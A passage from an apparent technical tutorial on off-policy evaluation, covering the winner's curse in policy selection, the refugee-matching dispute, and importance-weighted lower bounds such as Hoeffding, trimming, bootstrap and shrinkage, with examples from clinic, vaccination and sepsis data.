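The overstatement is often smaller than this in real comparisons. Policies that treat most patients alike share most of their errors, and a shared error raises or lowers all the estimates together. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement is half as large. It also shrinks when one policy is clearly better than the others. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, the overstatement is 0.85 standard errors when all three are equally good, 0.54 when neighboring options differ by one standard error, and 0.21 when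 they differ by two. The original paper gave the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them.

### Choosing among 256 trained policies

Offline reinforcement learning routinely involves choosing among many policies, because each combination of hyperparameters, such as network size, learning rate and length of training, produces a different one. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies on each of several simulated control tasks. They ran every policy in the simulator for 100 episodes to measure its actual value, which an analyst with only a fixed dataset could not do.

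They used three algorithms of the time:

- Behavior cloning, with 64 policies per task, copies the recorded actions.
- Critic regularized regression (CRR), with 128, also copies recorded actions but favors those with high estimated values.
- D4PG, with 64, is a descendant of the DDPG algorithm from the Hopper experiments. It moves the policy toward whatever actions its Q-function (the "critic") rates highest.

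All three methods fitted their Q-functions with the same update, so any differences came from how they chose the policy. The Q-functions overestimated value on every task, most for D4PG and least for behavior cloning. The worst case was a set of tasks in which a simulated humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom uses its own camera to move along corridors and across gaps. D4PG's policy had the highest estimated value on these tasks but performed the worst.

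This failure is more serious than the winner's curse among unbiased estimates, where any policy's estimate can be too high by chance. Here extrapolation error had raised one algorithm's estimates far above the rest, so picking the highest estimate meant picking the algorithm with the largest bias. Measuring each estimate's random error more carefully would not have helped.

Paine and colleagues then re-estimated every policy's value by fitted Q evaluation on the same data, instead of using the Q-functions from training. This reduced the overestimation considerably for all algorithms and tasks. For behavior cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between estimated and actual values (1 means an identical order) was above 0.9 on most tasks. Trying out the five top-ranked policies from either algorithm would often have found one almost as good as the best in the set. But for D4PG on the humanoid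 tasks, the new estimates were still much too high and the ranking was still poor, which also worsened rankings that mixed the three algorithms.

Errors that all the estimates share may leave the ranking of policies unchanged. For this reason, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, treat choosing among policies as a different problem from estimating the value of one. They add that the best way to rank depends on what the user wants, such as a shortlist that contains the best policy or a small loss if the shortlist misses it. Fitted Q evaluation also has its own hyperparameters, and Paine and colleagues left open how to choose them without running the policies.

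### Accurate models that give false gains

Many researchers use a predictive model to choose a policy and then use a model to estimate how much the policy would gain. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) measured how common this is in one leading journal, *Management Science*. A keyword search covering 2015 to 2024 returned 875 papers, which a language model narrowed to 111 based on their titles and abstracts. The researchers read those 111 in full and kept the 55 that fitted a model, used it to optimize a decision and evaluated the result on historical data.

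Of the 55 papers, 53 (96%) used the direct method, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with the same model used to choose it. To defend their estimates, 25 papers cited the model's accuracy and 19 cited its stability, for instance that the gain changed little when the model was refitted to resampled data. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization used to choose the policy. The search favored papers that report a gain in the abstract, so the 96% figure probably doesn't hold for the journal as a whole.

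Accuracy, stability, random assignment and a separate evaluation sample all sound like reasonable protection. Bastani and colleagues give two examples in which they fail.

In the first, a treatment can have any strength $t$ from 0 to 1. An experimenter assigns strengths uniformly at random and collects unlimited data without noise. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of $y_{\max}$ at strength $t_0$, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at full strength. An analyst fits a single line through the origin, and least squares gives it a slope of $(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/2$. Since the line only goes up, the analyst chooses full strength, where the true outcome is 0. The overstatement is therefore the whole of the prediction:

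$$\hat r(1)-\bar r(1)=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}.$$

The average squared error over the data is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(4-\varepsilon)}{12}\,y_{\max}^2,\qquad \varepsilon=1-t_0,$$

which goes to zero as the peak moves toward full strength. With the peak at 0.99, the line accounts for 96% of the variation in outcomes. It also predicts 99.5% of the peak outcome for a treatment that achieves nothing. The line is badly wrong only for the 1% of patients beyond the peak, who hardly affect the average, and the chosen policy treats everyone the way those patients were treated.

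Unlike the clinic, which had no data on dose D, the experimenter here has unlimited data on strengths right up to the maximum, but a straight line can't fit them. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single treatment variable. They argue that a model with many patient characteristics has many more small regions where errors can go unnoticed.

### A flexible model with the same problem

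A model flexible enough to fit the truth can also produce a false gain, because it needs regularization, a penalty or other restraint that keeps it from fitting noise. The second example shows how this happens.

Suppose refugees go to either a city or a town, and nearly all go to the city. Each has one characteristic $x$, such as a standardized education score, which averages 0. The true average outcome for a refugee is $bx$ in both places, with $b > 0$, so every way of assigning refugees does equally well. The model has one coefficient for $x$ in both places and another that applies only in the city. The data from the city give a good estimate of the sum of the two coefficients, which is $b$, but too few refugees went to the town to estimate each coefficient accurately.

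Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. Splitting $b$ evenly gives a penalty of $b^2/4+b^2/4=b^2/2$, compared with $b^2$ if one coefficient takes it all. So the fitted model predicts $bx$ for the city, which is right, and $bx/2$ for the town, which is wrong. For anyone with a negative $x$, the town now looks better. The resulting policy sends these people to the town, and the model overstates its value by

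$$\frac{b}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|x|\,\mathbf 1(x<0)\,\big]=\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.20\,b$$

when $x$ has a standard normal distribution. The factor $\mathbf 1(x<0)$ is 1 for people with a negative $x$ and 0 for everyone else.

Bastani and colleagues prove a version for finite samples. With high probability, the average prediction error goes to zero as the dataset grows, while the overstatement stays above a fixed fraction of $b$. The result requires the town's share of refugees to shrink as the dataset grows. If that share stayed the same, enough data would separate the two coefficients, and the bias would disappear with a suitably weakened penalty. The example matters most for treatments or types of people that stay rare even in large datasets.

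### Why a second sample does not remove the bias

Splitting the sample is the standard cure for the winner's curse. An analyst chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ on one part of the data and evaluates it on another, where the lucky errors that helped it win don't recur. But if the evaluation consists of fitting a second model $\hat r$ and averaging its predictions, the expected overstatement is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid x)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,a)]-\bar r(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

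The inner expectation averages over all the evaluation samples the analyst might have drawn, which removes the random part of the model's error and leaves the part that every sample would reproduce. The optimizer selects actions with high predictions, whichever part of the error raises them, so it tends to choose actions for which both parts are positive. In the straight-line example, both halves of an unlimited dataset give exactly the same line. In the ridge example, both halves split $b$ in nearly the same way. This stability, which 19 of the surveyed papers cited in their favor, allows the error to persist.

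The clinic's mistake, by contrast, came from a few lucky recoveries on B and C, which made its line slope upward. With a fresh hundred patients, the line would slope downward in most repetitions, so an analyst who split the data this way would usually notice the mistake. Sample splitting works well against luck, but whether it is enough depends on how much of the model's error is due to luck, which an analyst can't tell from the predictions alone.

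Several statistical corrections use the full sample to adjust the estimate for the best-looking policy, so they lose no data. According to Bastani and colleagues, these corrections generally assume that the predictions are unbiased. This assumption holds when the choice is among a few treatments, each given to everybody, because the estimates are then plain averages, but it usually fails when a model tailors the treatment to the individual.

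### The dispute over refugee matching

*Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) proposed using machine learning to decide where refugees should settle. The method predicts each person's chance of employment in each location, then finds the assignment with the highest total predicted employment within each location's capacity. The Immigration Policy Lab (2019), the research group behind the project, reported employment gains of 40% to 70% in tests on historical data in the United States and Switzerland. These figures came from the same predictions used to choose the assignments.

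To test this kind of evaluation, Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the American problem in which matching refugees to locations could not raise expected employment. They generated refugees with the published mix of ages, nationalities and education, and assigned them at random to 43 locations in the published proportions. Each person's chance of employment was the average of a score for the person and a score for the location. A different assignment can change who finds work, but it can't change the expected number who do, as long as every location is full.

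Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimized the assignment of another 1,000. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study, the predicted gain in employment was around 60%. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains. The researchers then evaluated the assignment with models refitted to resampled data. This removed most of the bias for random forests, though they saw sizable errors in other versions of the simulation. The bias of the boosted trees shrank but remained large, and the bias of the third type did not change. Importance weighting was right on average but much too noisy to be useful with 1,000 people spread over 43 locations.

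The simulation shows that the evaluation method can report a large gain where there is none, but not that the gain in the real data was false.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by re-estimating the real gains with importance weighting, which uses no predictions, and with the doubly robust estimator. They evaluated refugees whose records had not been used to fit the models, and argued that the resettlement agency's past assignments were close to random. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals, over an observed employment rate of about 34%. "Pooled" means they treated all locations with less than 1% of the assignments as a single destination, which reduces the largest weights.

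| Data and models | Model alone | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Updated | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Updated, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

Six further analyses estimated the assignment probabilities differently or matched arrivals one at a time. Across all ten analyses, the importance-weighted gain ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and four of its intervals included zero. The gain varied less under a variant of the doubly robust estimator, which adjusts the weights to the matches observed in each location. It ranged from 8.0 to 14.7 points, and every interval was above zero.

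Bansak and colleagues call the estimates consistent in magnitude. That overstates how well the importance-weighted estimates agree with the others, but the results still suggest that the original gain was not mostly winner's curse. If it had been, the estimates that correct for winner's curse should have been much lower than the model's, yet importance weighting gave a higher figure than the model in six of the ten analyses. The ten analyses are weaker evidence than ten separate studies would be, because the original and updated datasets cover largely the same months and so probably many of the same refugees.

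Their explanation again involves regularization, but with the opposite effect. In the ridge example, the penalty made the model predict a difference between city and town that didn't exist. A penalty can also shrink real differences, so that the model finds a good assignment but predicts too small a gain from it. An analyst can't tell which of the two has happened from the model's accuracy on past data.

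Bastani and colleagues have the stronger argument about method, because a gain estimated only from a model's predictions is poor evidence, however accurate and stable the model is. But the evidence in this case favors Bansak and colleagues. The gain is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. For the original data, the importance-weighted interval runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the model's estimate.

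A trial would be more direct evidence. Switzerland has been running a randomized trial since 2020. About half of the asylum seekers in it receive a recommendation aimed at employment three years later, according to Stanford HAI's *Using Machine Learning to Help Refugees Succeed*. The Global Compact on Refugees' undated page *GeoMatch* lists the outcomes as not yet ready for analysis.

### An untouched test set

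The reliable way to evaluate a policy is to choose it without looking at the outcomes in a held-out part of the data, then apply importance weighting or the doubly robust estimator to that part. This works where a second model fails because, given coverage and known action probabilities, neither estimator has a systematic error that optimization could exploit.

However, the test set can't be used to choose the policy. If an analyst evaluates 100 policies on it and reports the best result, that estimate is again too high by up to 2.5 standard errors.

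*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives a real example. It uses data from an experiment that randomly assigned about 680,000 patients of an American pharmacy chain to one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or to a control group. The researchers fitted random forests to about 475,000 of the patients and chose the message with the highest predicted vaccination rate for each person. The forests predicted that this would raise the rate by 20%. Importance weighting on the other 203,429 patients gave an estimated increase of 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

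The test was weak despite its size. Importance weighting gives zero weight to any patient who didn't receive the message the policy would have chosen for them, and only about 4.5% of the test patients, roughly 9,000 people, could be expected to have received it.

### Choosing gains that a test can confirm

Bastani and colleagues therefore propose choosing the policy with the later significance test in mind. They look for policies that score well on both the expected gain over the logging policy and the expected z-score, which is the gain divided by the standard error of its importance-weighted estimate. A higher z-score means a better chance of passing the test.

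A simplified case shows why the two conflict. Suppose a pharmacy sent ten messages at random, each to a tenth of its patients, and the resulting vaccination rates were spaced one percentage point apart. Always sending the best message would raise the overall rate by 4.5 points, while choosing at random among the best five would raise it by only 2.5. The estimate for the first policy gives a weight of 10 to a tenth of the patients and 0 to the rest, while the estimate for the second gives a weight of 2 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The standard error is about three times as large for the first policy, so its z-score is only 60% of the second's, and its gain is harder to confirm even though it is larger.

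The full method applies this reasoning to each individual:

1. Fit a model to the training data that predicts the mean and spread of the outcome for every person and treatment.
2. For each possible size of gain, find the policy that the model predicts would achieve it with the smallest standard error.
3. Discard any policy that another one beats on both gain and z-score, and choose among the rest.
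4. Evaluate the choice by importance weighting on the test set.

The policies with the highest z-scores stay close to the logging policy and usually leave each person's treatment partly to chance. In the vaccination data, one policy had about the same estimated gain as the original choice, 3.5%, and its gain was significant at the 95% level. It fixed the message for 47% of patients and randomized it for the others. Another policy randomized the message for everyone. Its estimated gain was half as large but significant at the 99% level. Bastani and colleagues evaluated the whole range of policies on the test set and appear to have picked these two by their results, so the stated confidence levels are probably somewhat too high.

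The model's predictions for these policies were also far too optimistic. The method guards against this with the test and leaves the predictions uncorrected. In a refugee simulation where matching could not raise employment, the model again predicted large gains, but no candidate policy had a significant gain on the test set. When the simulation included small real differences in how well each person would do in each location, the assignment with the highest predicted employment still failed the test, while the new method found policies with similar gains that passed at the 99% level.

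## How can reweighted data give a lower bound on a policy's value?

In the clinic's records, "always C" has the highest estimate because one patient received dose C and recovered. A lower bound, also calculated from the records, takes into account how little data that is. If the clinic collected its data many times and recalculated the bound each time, the policy's true value would be at or above the bound in at least 95% of the repetitions, or whatever share the analyst chooses.

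Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound for the average of independent outcomes with a known range. If $m$ patients have outcomes between 0 and 1 that average $\bar r$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true average is at least

$$\bar r-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, the deduction is 0.13 for the 90 patients on A, 0.41 for the nine on B and 1.22 for the one on C.

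| Policy | Patients | Observed success rate | 95% lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Always B | 9 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Always C | 1 | 1.00 | below 0 | 0.30 |

The lower bounds rank the doses in their true order, the reverse of their ranking by observed rate. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of outcomes within the range, so the bounds it gives are usually lower than necessary. An exact calculation for success-or-failure outcomes gives lower bounds of 0.51, 0.34 and 0.05, in the same order.

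Each of these bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one of the three is too high may be as much as 15%. The usual correction divides $\delta$ by the number of policies, which lowers the bound to 0.45 for A and 0.19 for B. The bounds fall slowly as the number of policies grows, and with 100 policies to compare, the bound for A would still be 0.39.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) avoid the correction in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* by splitting the data. They use a fifth of the records to find a single candidate policy and the rest to compute one lower bound on its value.

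### Why importance weights loosen the bound

The clinic can average the outcomes for each dose separately because its patients are interchangeable and each policy gives everyone the same dose. In most problems the analyst has to apply the inequality to the weighted rewards $w_ir_i$, whose average is the importance-weighting estimate. These range from 0 to the largest possible weight, $b$, and the lower bound becomes

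$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IW}}(\pi)-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the clinic's 100 records, the square root is 0.122. The largest weight for "always A" is 1.11, so its bound barely changes, from 0.47 to 0.46. For "always B", the largest weight is 11.1, and the bound drops from 0.26 to −0.69. The bound for "always C" is −11.2. Neither negative bound is informative, because a success rate can't be below 0.

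Sequences of decisions make this much worse because the weights of the individual decisions multiply. If patients came for ten visits and the target policy gave B every time, the largest possible weight would be about 29 billion. The number of records needed grows with the square of the range. To bring the deduction for "always B" down to 0.1, the clinic would need about 18,500 patients with one visit each, or 2.3 million with two visits each.

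### Effective sample size

A quick way to see how much data supports a weighted estimate is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n)^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_n^2}.$$

*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) explains the effective sample size, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$, as the number of records collected under the target policy that would give an estimate of about the same quality as the reweighted data. When all the nonzero weights are equal, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of records with nonzero weight, so it is 90 for "always A", 9 for "always B" and 1 for "always C".

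Unequal weights can make the effective sample size far smaller than the number of records in use. Consider a policy that gives A to half the patients and C to the other half. The clinic's data include 90 patients on A, each with a weight of 0.56, and one on C, with a weight of 50. The effective sample size of these 91 records is about 4. The patient on C recovered, which alone adds 0.50 to the estimate of the policy's value. The estimate is 0.80, while the true value is 0.45.

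A large effective sample size is weaker evidence of a reliable estimate than a small one is of an unreliable estimate. If by chance nobody had received C, the same policy would have an effective sample size of 90, because all the remaining weights would be equal. But the average weight would be 0.5 instead of about 1, so it helps to check both numbers.

In the Korean stroke study, the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the sample. Rhee cites 10% as a common minimum for a reliable estimate. The largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$. Capping the weights at 10 reduced the variance, but the resulting doubly robust estimate still differed from the fitted Q evaluation estimate by 0.055, about eight times the learned policy's apparent advantage over the doctors (0.0069).

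### Cutting off the largest values

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a lower bound that does not depend on the largest possible importance weight. The method rescales the total reward of each recorded sequence to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the sequence's importance weight to get $X_i$. The average of $X_i$ over repeated sampling is the policy's value, which is at most 1, but a single $X_i$ can be very large.

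Their method replaces every $X_i$ above a threshold $c$ with $c$ itself. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the average of the trimmed values $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$ is also a lower bound on the policy's value. With one threshold for all sequences, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar Y-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

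where $\bar Y$ is the average of the trimmed values and $s_Y^2$ their sample variance. The threshold replaces the largest possible value. It appears in a term that shrinks like $1/n$, whereas the range in Hoeffding's bound shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

A high threshold increases the middle term, and a low one lowers the average too much. The theorem requires the analyst to fix $c$ without looking at the data used for the bound. Trying many thresholds on the same data and keeping the highest bound would bring back the winner's curse. Thomas and colleagues therefore choose the threshold on 5% of the data and compute the bound on the other 95%.

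They tested the method on mountain car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They had 100,000 recorded sequences of up to 20 decisions. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was well over a billion. The best threshold was around 100.

| Method | What the deduction depends on | 95% lower bound |
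|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | The threshold and the scatter of the trimmed values | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | The whole observed distribution, up to its largest value | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | The scatter, and the largest possible value divided by about $n$ | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | The largest possible value divided by $\sqrt n$ | −5,831,000 |

All four bounds are valid, but the last two are useless for a quantity that can't be negative. Anderson's inequality also requires all the data to come from one logging policy, while the trimming method allows several.

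The method still needs a lot of data. On the clinic's 100 records, it gives a lower bound of 0.35 for "always A", which is worse than the 0.46 from Hoeffding's inequality. This is because the weights are small and there is no long tail to remove.

Thomas and colleagues also tested it on a simulator of online advertising, built from a large company's website records. The logging policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per sequence of 20 advertisements, and the new policy about 0.086. The 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077 with 2 million sequences, just enough to show an improvement, and 0.0803 with 5 million. A hospital can't collect that many sequences, though a website with several hundred thousand visitors a day can.

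The 95% confidence level accounts only for random sampling error. In their companion paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee becomes approximate if the environment changes after the data were collected, which they say is why advertisers often retrain their systems every day.

### Bootstrap bounds

The bootstrap is a statistical method that estimates how much a result would vary between datasets by resampling the one dataset available. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, describe how to turn any off-policy estimator into a lower bound:

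1. Draw $n$ sequences at random from the $n$ recorded ones, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Estimate the target policy's value from this resampled dataset.
3. Repeat both steps many times, for example 2,000.
4. Sort the estimates from lowest to highest. For a 95% bound, take the one 5% of the way up, which is the 100th of 2,000.

In the clinic, bootstrapping the importance-weighting estimate gives lower bounds of about 0.51 for "always A", 0.22 for "always B" and 0 for "always C". Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the same weighted rewards gives 0.46, −0.69 and −11.2. According to Hanna and colleagues, earlier experiments showed that bootstrapping can cut the data needed to about a tenth.

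However, the bootstrap has no guarantee for a finite dataset, because it assumes that resampled datasets vary as real ones would. This assumption fails for dose C, which only one patient received. Suppose the analyst divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which is called self-normalized or weighted importance sampling. Every resampled dataset that includes that patient then gives an estimate of exactly 1.00, and the others give no estimate. The bootstrap lower bound for "always C" is therefore 1.00, although the policy's true value is 0.30.

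In their paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns. They ran 100,000 trials at each sample size, from 20 to 2,000. Their trimming bound never exceeded the true mean, so it was lower than a 95% bound has to be. A bootstrap adjusted for skewed data exceeded the true mean about 5% of the time at every sample size, as intended. They call an algorithm that relies on the bootstrap "semi-safe" because it would be safe if a reasonable but false assumption were true.

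### Using the bound to decide when to deploy

Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, used bootstrap bounds to decide when a policy learned from someone else's data is ready to replace the existing one. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Collect a new batch of sequences from the existing policy and split it into training and test data.
2. Add the training part to all the earlier training data, and continue training the new policy offline.
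3. Compute a 95% bootstrap lower bound for the new policy on the fresh test data.
4. Deploy the policy if the bound is above the existing policy's average return. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

They tried this on mountain car and on a task in which a motor swings a pendulum upright. In both, the existing policy was partly trained and took random actions 30% of the time. They used most of the data for testing, including 280 of the 300 sequences in each mountain car batch.

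In both tasks, some of the learning algorithms produced policies better than the existing one. Bounds from a fitted model of the environment and from a self-normalized doubly robust estimator showed this improvement, but the bound from self-normalized importance weighting never did. For one algorithm in mountain car, the first two bounds showed the improvement by the fourth batch. The importance-weighting bound for that algorithm missed the policy's true value by 49 points on average, compared with 8 for the model and 6 for the doubly robust estimator. It missed by less, 29 points, for a policy trained to copy the recorded actions, because such a policy keeps the weights moderate.

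The model did well partly because these tasks are easy to model. In mountain car, it had to predict only the next position and speed. Hanna and colleagues point out that if a model can't represent the environment, its bootstrap estimates converge to a wrong value as the data grow. Resampling can't reveal this error because every resampled dataset reproduces it, and a second evaluation model has the same weakness.

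Abdelwahed and colleagues also compared each bound with the policy's actual performance in the simulator over 40 runs of mountain car. The bounds were too high in at most 5% of runs, except in two cases where the rate was slightly higher. This is encouraging, but with 40 runs, each failure adds 2.5 percentage points to the rate, so the test could easily miss a true failure rate of 10%.

The 5% also applies to each pass through the loop separately. If the new policy were only as good as the old one and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement, at least one of ten independent tests would do so about 40% of the time. Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence weakens over repeated tests. An analyst who wants 95% confidence in the whole process could divide the 5% among the planned tests, but this would make each test's bound lower.

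### Shrinking the weights

Instead of subtracting a margin from the usual estimate, an analyst can shrink the large weights so that the estimate itself tends to be low. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, add a small constant $\gamma$ to the logging probability:

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)+\gamma},\qquad \tilde V(\pi)=\frac{\tilde w_1r_1+\tilde w_2r_2+\dots+\tilde w_nr_n}{n}.$$

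Setting $\gamma=0.05$ lowers the weight of the patient on dose C from 1/0.01 = 100 to 1/(0.01 + 0.05) = 16.7, which lowers the estimate for "always C" from 1.00 to 0.17. The weight of each patient on A falls only from 1.11 to 1.05, so the constant has the largest effect where the logging policy rarely took the action.

Clipping is an older method with a similar effect. One version replaces every logging probability below $\gamma$ with $\gamma$. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, apply a logarithm to the weighted reward instead, so that it grows ever more slowly as the weight increases. In terms of rewards, their estimate is

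$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\big(1+\lambda w_i r_i\big).$$

The table applies the three methods to the clinic's data, with $\gamma=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.1$.

| Policy | True value | Ordinary weights | Clipped | Constant added | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Always B | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Always C | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

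Clipping at 0.05 doesn't change the estimate for B, whose logging probability is 0.09, so B still ranks above A. The two smoother methods put all three doses in the right order.

A shrunken estimate can still be too high by luck. Gabbianelli and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimates with the added constant exceed the true values by no more than

$$\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{2\gamma n}$$

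for all $|\Pi|$ policies at once. Subtracting this amount gives a lower bound for each. The amount is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest shrunken estimate also has the highest lower bound, and the analyst doesn't need a separate penalty for uncertainty.

For the clinic's four policies, the deduction at $\gamma=0.05$ is 0.44, which leaves little of any estimate. A larger $\gamma$ lowers the estimates but also reduces the deduction. Gabbianelli and colleagues recommend $\gamma=0.23$ for this number of policies and records. The estimates for A, B and C are then 0.48, 0.19 and 0.04, and the deduction is 0.10, so the lower bounds are 0.38, 0.09 and less than 0. Hoeffding's inequality with ordinary weights and a correction for four policies gives 0.44 for A and −0.98 for B, so adding the constant lowers the bound slightly where data are plentiful but raises it a lot where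 they are scarce.

The improvement is possible because the errors of importance weighting are asymmetric. If rewards are never negative, one huge weight can make an estimate far too high, but the estimate can never fall below zero. Bounds that allow for equally large errors in both directions therefore subtract too much from the estimate. As with ordinary importance weighting, zero has to be the worst possible outcome, because shrinking the weights pulls every estimate toward zero.

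Gabbianelli and colleagues tested their method on an artificial decision problem built from a letter-recognition dataset. Clipping and adding a constant performed almost identically and worked well for most values of $\gamma$. A competing method that subtracts a penalty based on the sum of the weights was very sensitive to its settings, because some logging probabilities were as low as $10^{-100}$.

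Sakhi and colleagues compared the resulting bounds on similar problems. In one of them they measured the gap between each bound and the true value, as a share of the true value:

| Method | 256 records | 16,384 records |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized weights | 100% | 26% |
| Clipped weights with an empirical Bernstein bound | 92% | 14% |
| Constant added | 37% | 4.1% |
| Logarithm | 36% | 3.5% |

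They also ran 110 tests in which a method had to choose among the logging policy and three alternatives. Choosing by ordinary or self-normalized estimates sometimes led to a policy worse than the logging policy, but choosing by lower bounds never did. The logarithmic method found the best policy about as often as the self-normalized estimate did. These were single-step problems with known logging probabilities, so the results don't show how the methods would do on a hospital's records of long treatments.

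The self-normalized bound in the table comes from Kuzborskij and colleagues. It corrects for the bias of self-normalized weighting by repeatedly redrawing the actions from the logging policy and measuring how much the weights change. This requires the logging probability of every action in every recorded situation, including actions not taken.

Recent work extends these methods. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, combines pessimism with smoothing that raises the logging probability to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the patient on C would have a weight of 10 instead of 100. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, derive lower bounds for criteria other than the average, such as the mean of the worst outcomes. Their bounds stay finite even if the logging policy never takes some of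 the target policy's actions.

### Sepsis treatment

Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, shows how few patients an offline estimate may depend on. Doctors in intensive care decide every few hours what doses of fluid and blood-pressure-raising drugs to give. Several groups have trained policies on hospital records to make these decisions. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a 2018 study that evaluated such policies with self-normalized importance weighting.

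In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) examined how far such evaluations can be trusted. They divided the records of 19,275 patients into four-hour intervals, with 25 possible treatments in each. Survival counted as +100 and death as −100, discounted by the length of the stay. They trained a policy on 80% of the patients, evaluated it on the other 20%, and repeated this for 50 random splits.

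Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, only 25 on average had a weight above zero, because the learned policy prescribed a single treatment in each state and a single departure from it gave a patient's whole record a weight of zero. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size, though the usual formula gives the same number or a lower one. These patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout their stays.

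Ordinary importance weighting gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Self-normalized weighting gave plausible values, but it ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The only records that match this policy are those of patients who received neither fluids nor the drugs, and the patients whom doctors leave untreated are mostly less ill. Importance weights could correct for this only if the data contained enough severely ill patients who went untreated.

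A lower bound computed by resampling would not reliably reveal this error either, because it would account for how much outcomes vary among the untreated patients but not for their better initial health.

The model-based estimate was stable but far too high. The doctors' policy, with a death rate of 21%, has a value of about 30. If nobody died and stays were equally long, the value would be about 50. The model predicted about 70 for the learned policy, which would require every patient to survive and stays to be less than half as long. A self-normalized doubly robust estimator also gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy, but it used the same model. The advantage disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues left the model out.

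They recommend that researchers always examine the distribution of the weights and evaluate only policies similar to what doctors already do. They also suggest policies that allow several treatments in each state, which would match many more records and leave the final choice to the doctor.

Abdelwahed and colleagues later applied their bootstrap bounds to 19,418 sepsis patients from the same hospital database. They used three estimators to evaluate a learned policy at 20 points during training. The lower bound from self-normalized importance weighting never rose above the doctors' average result, although the estimate itself ended slightly above that average. The model-based bound showed no improvement. Only the doubly robust bound eventually exceeded the doctors' average.

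This is weak evidence for the policy. Two of the three bounds did not support it, and the researchers had no simulator to check which was right. They also used the same test patients for all 20 evaluations because they had too few to split among them, so the 95% confidence level no longer strictly holds.

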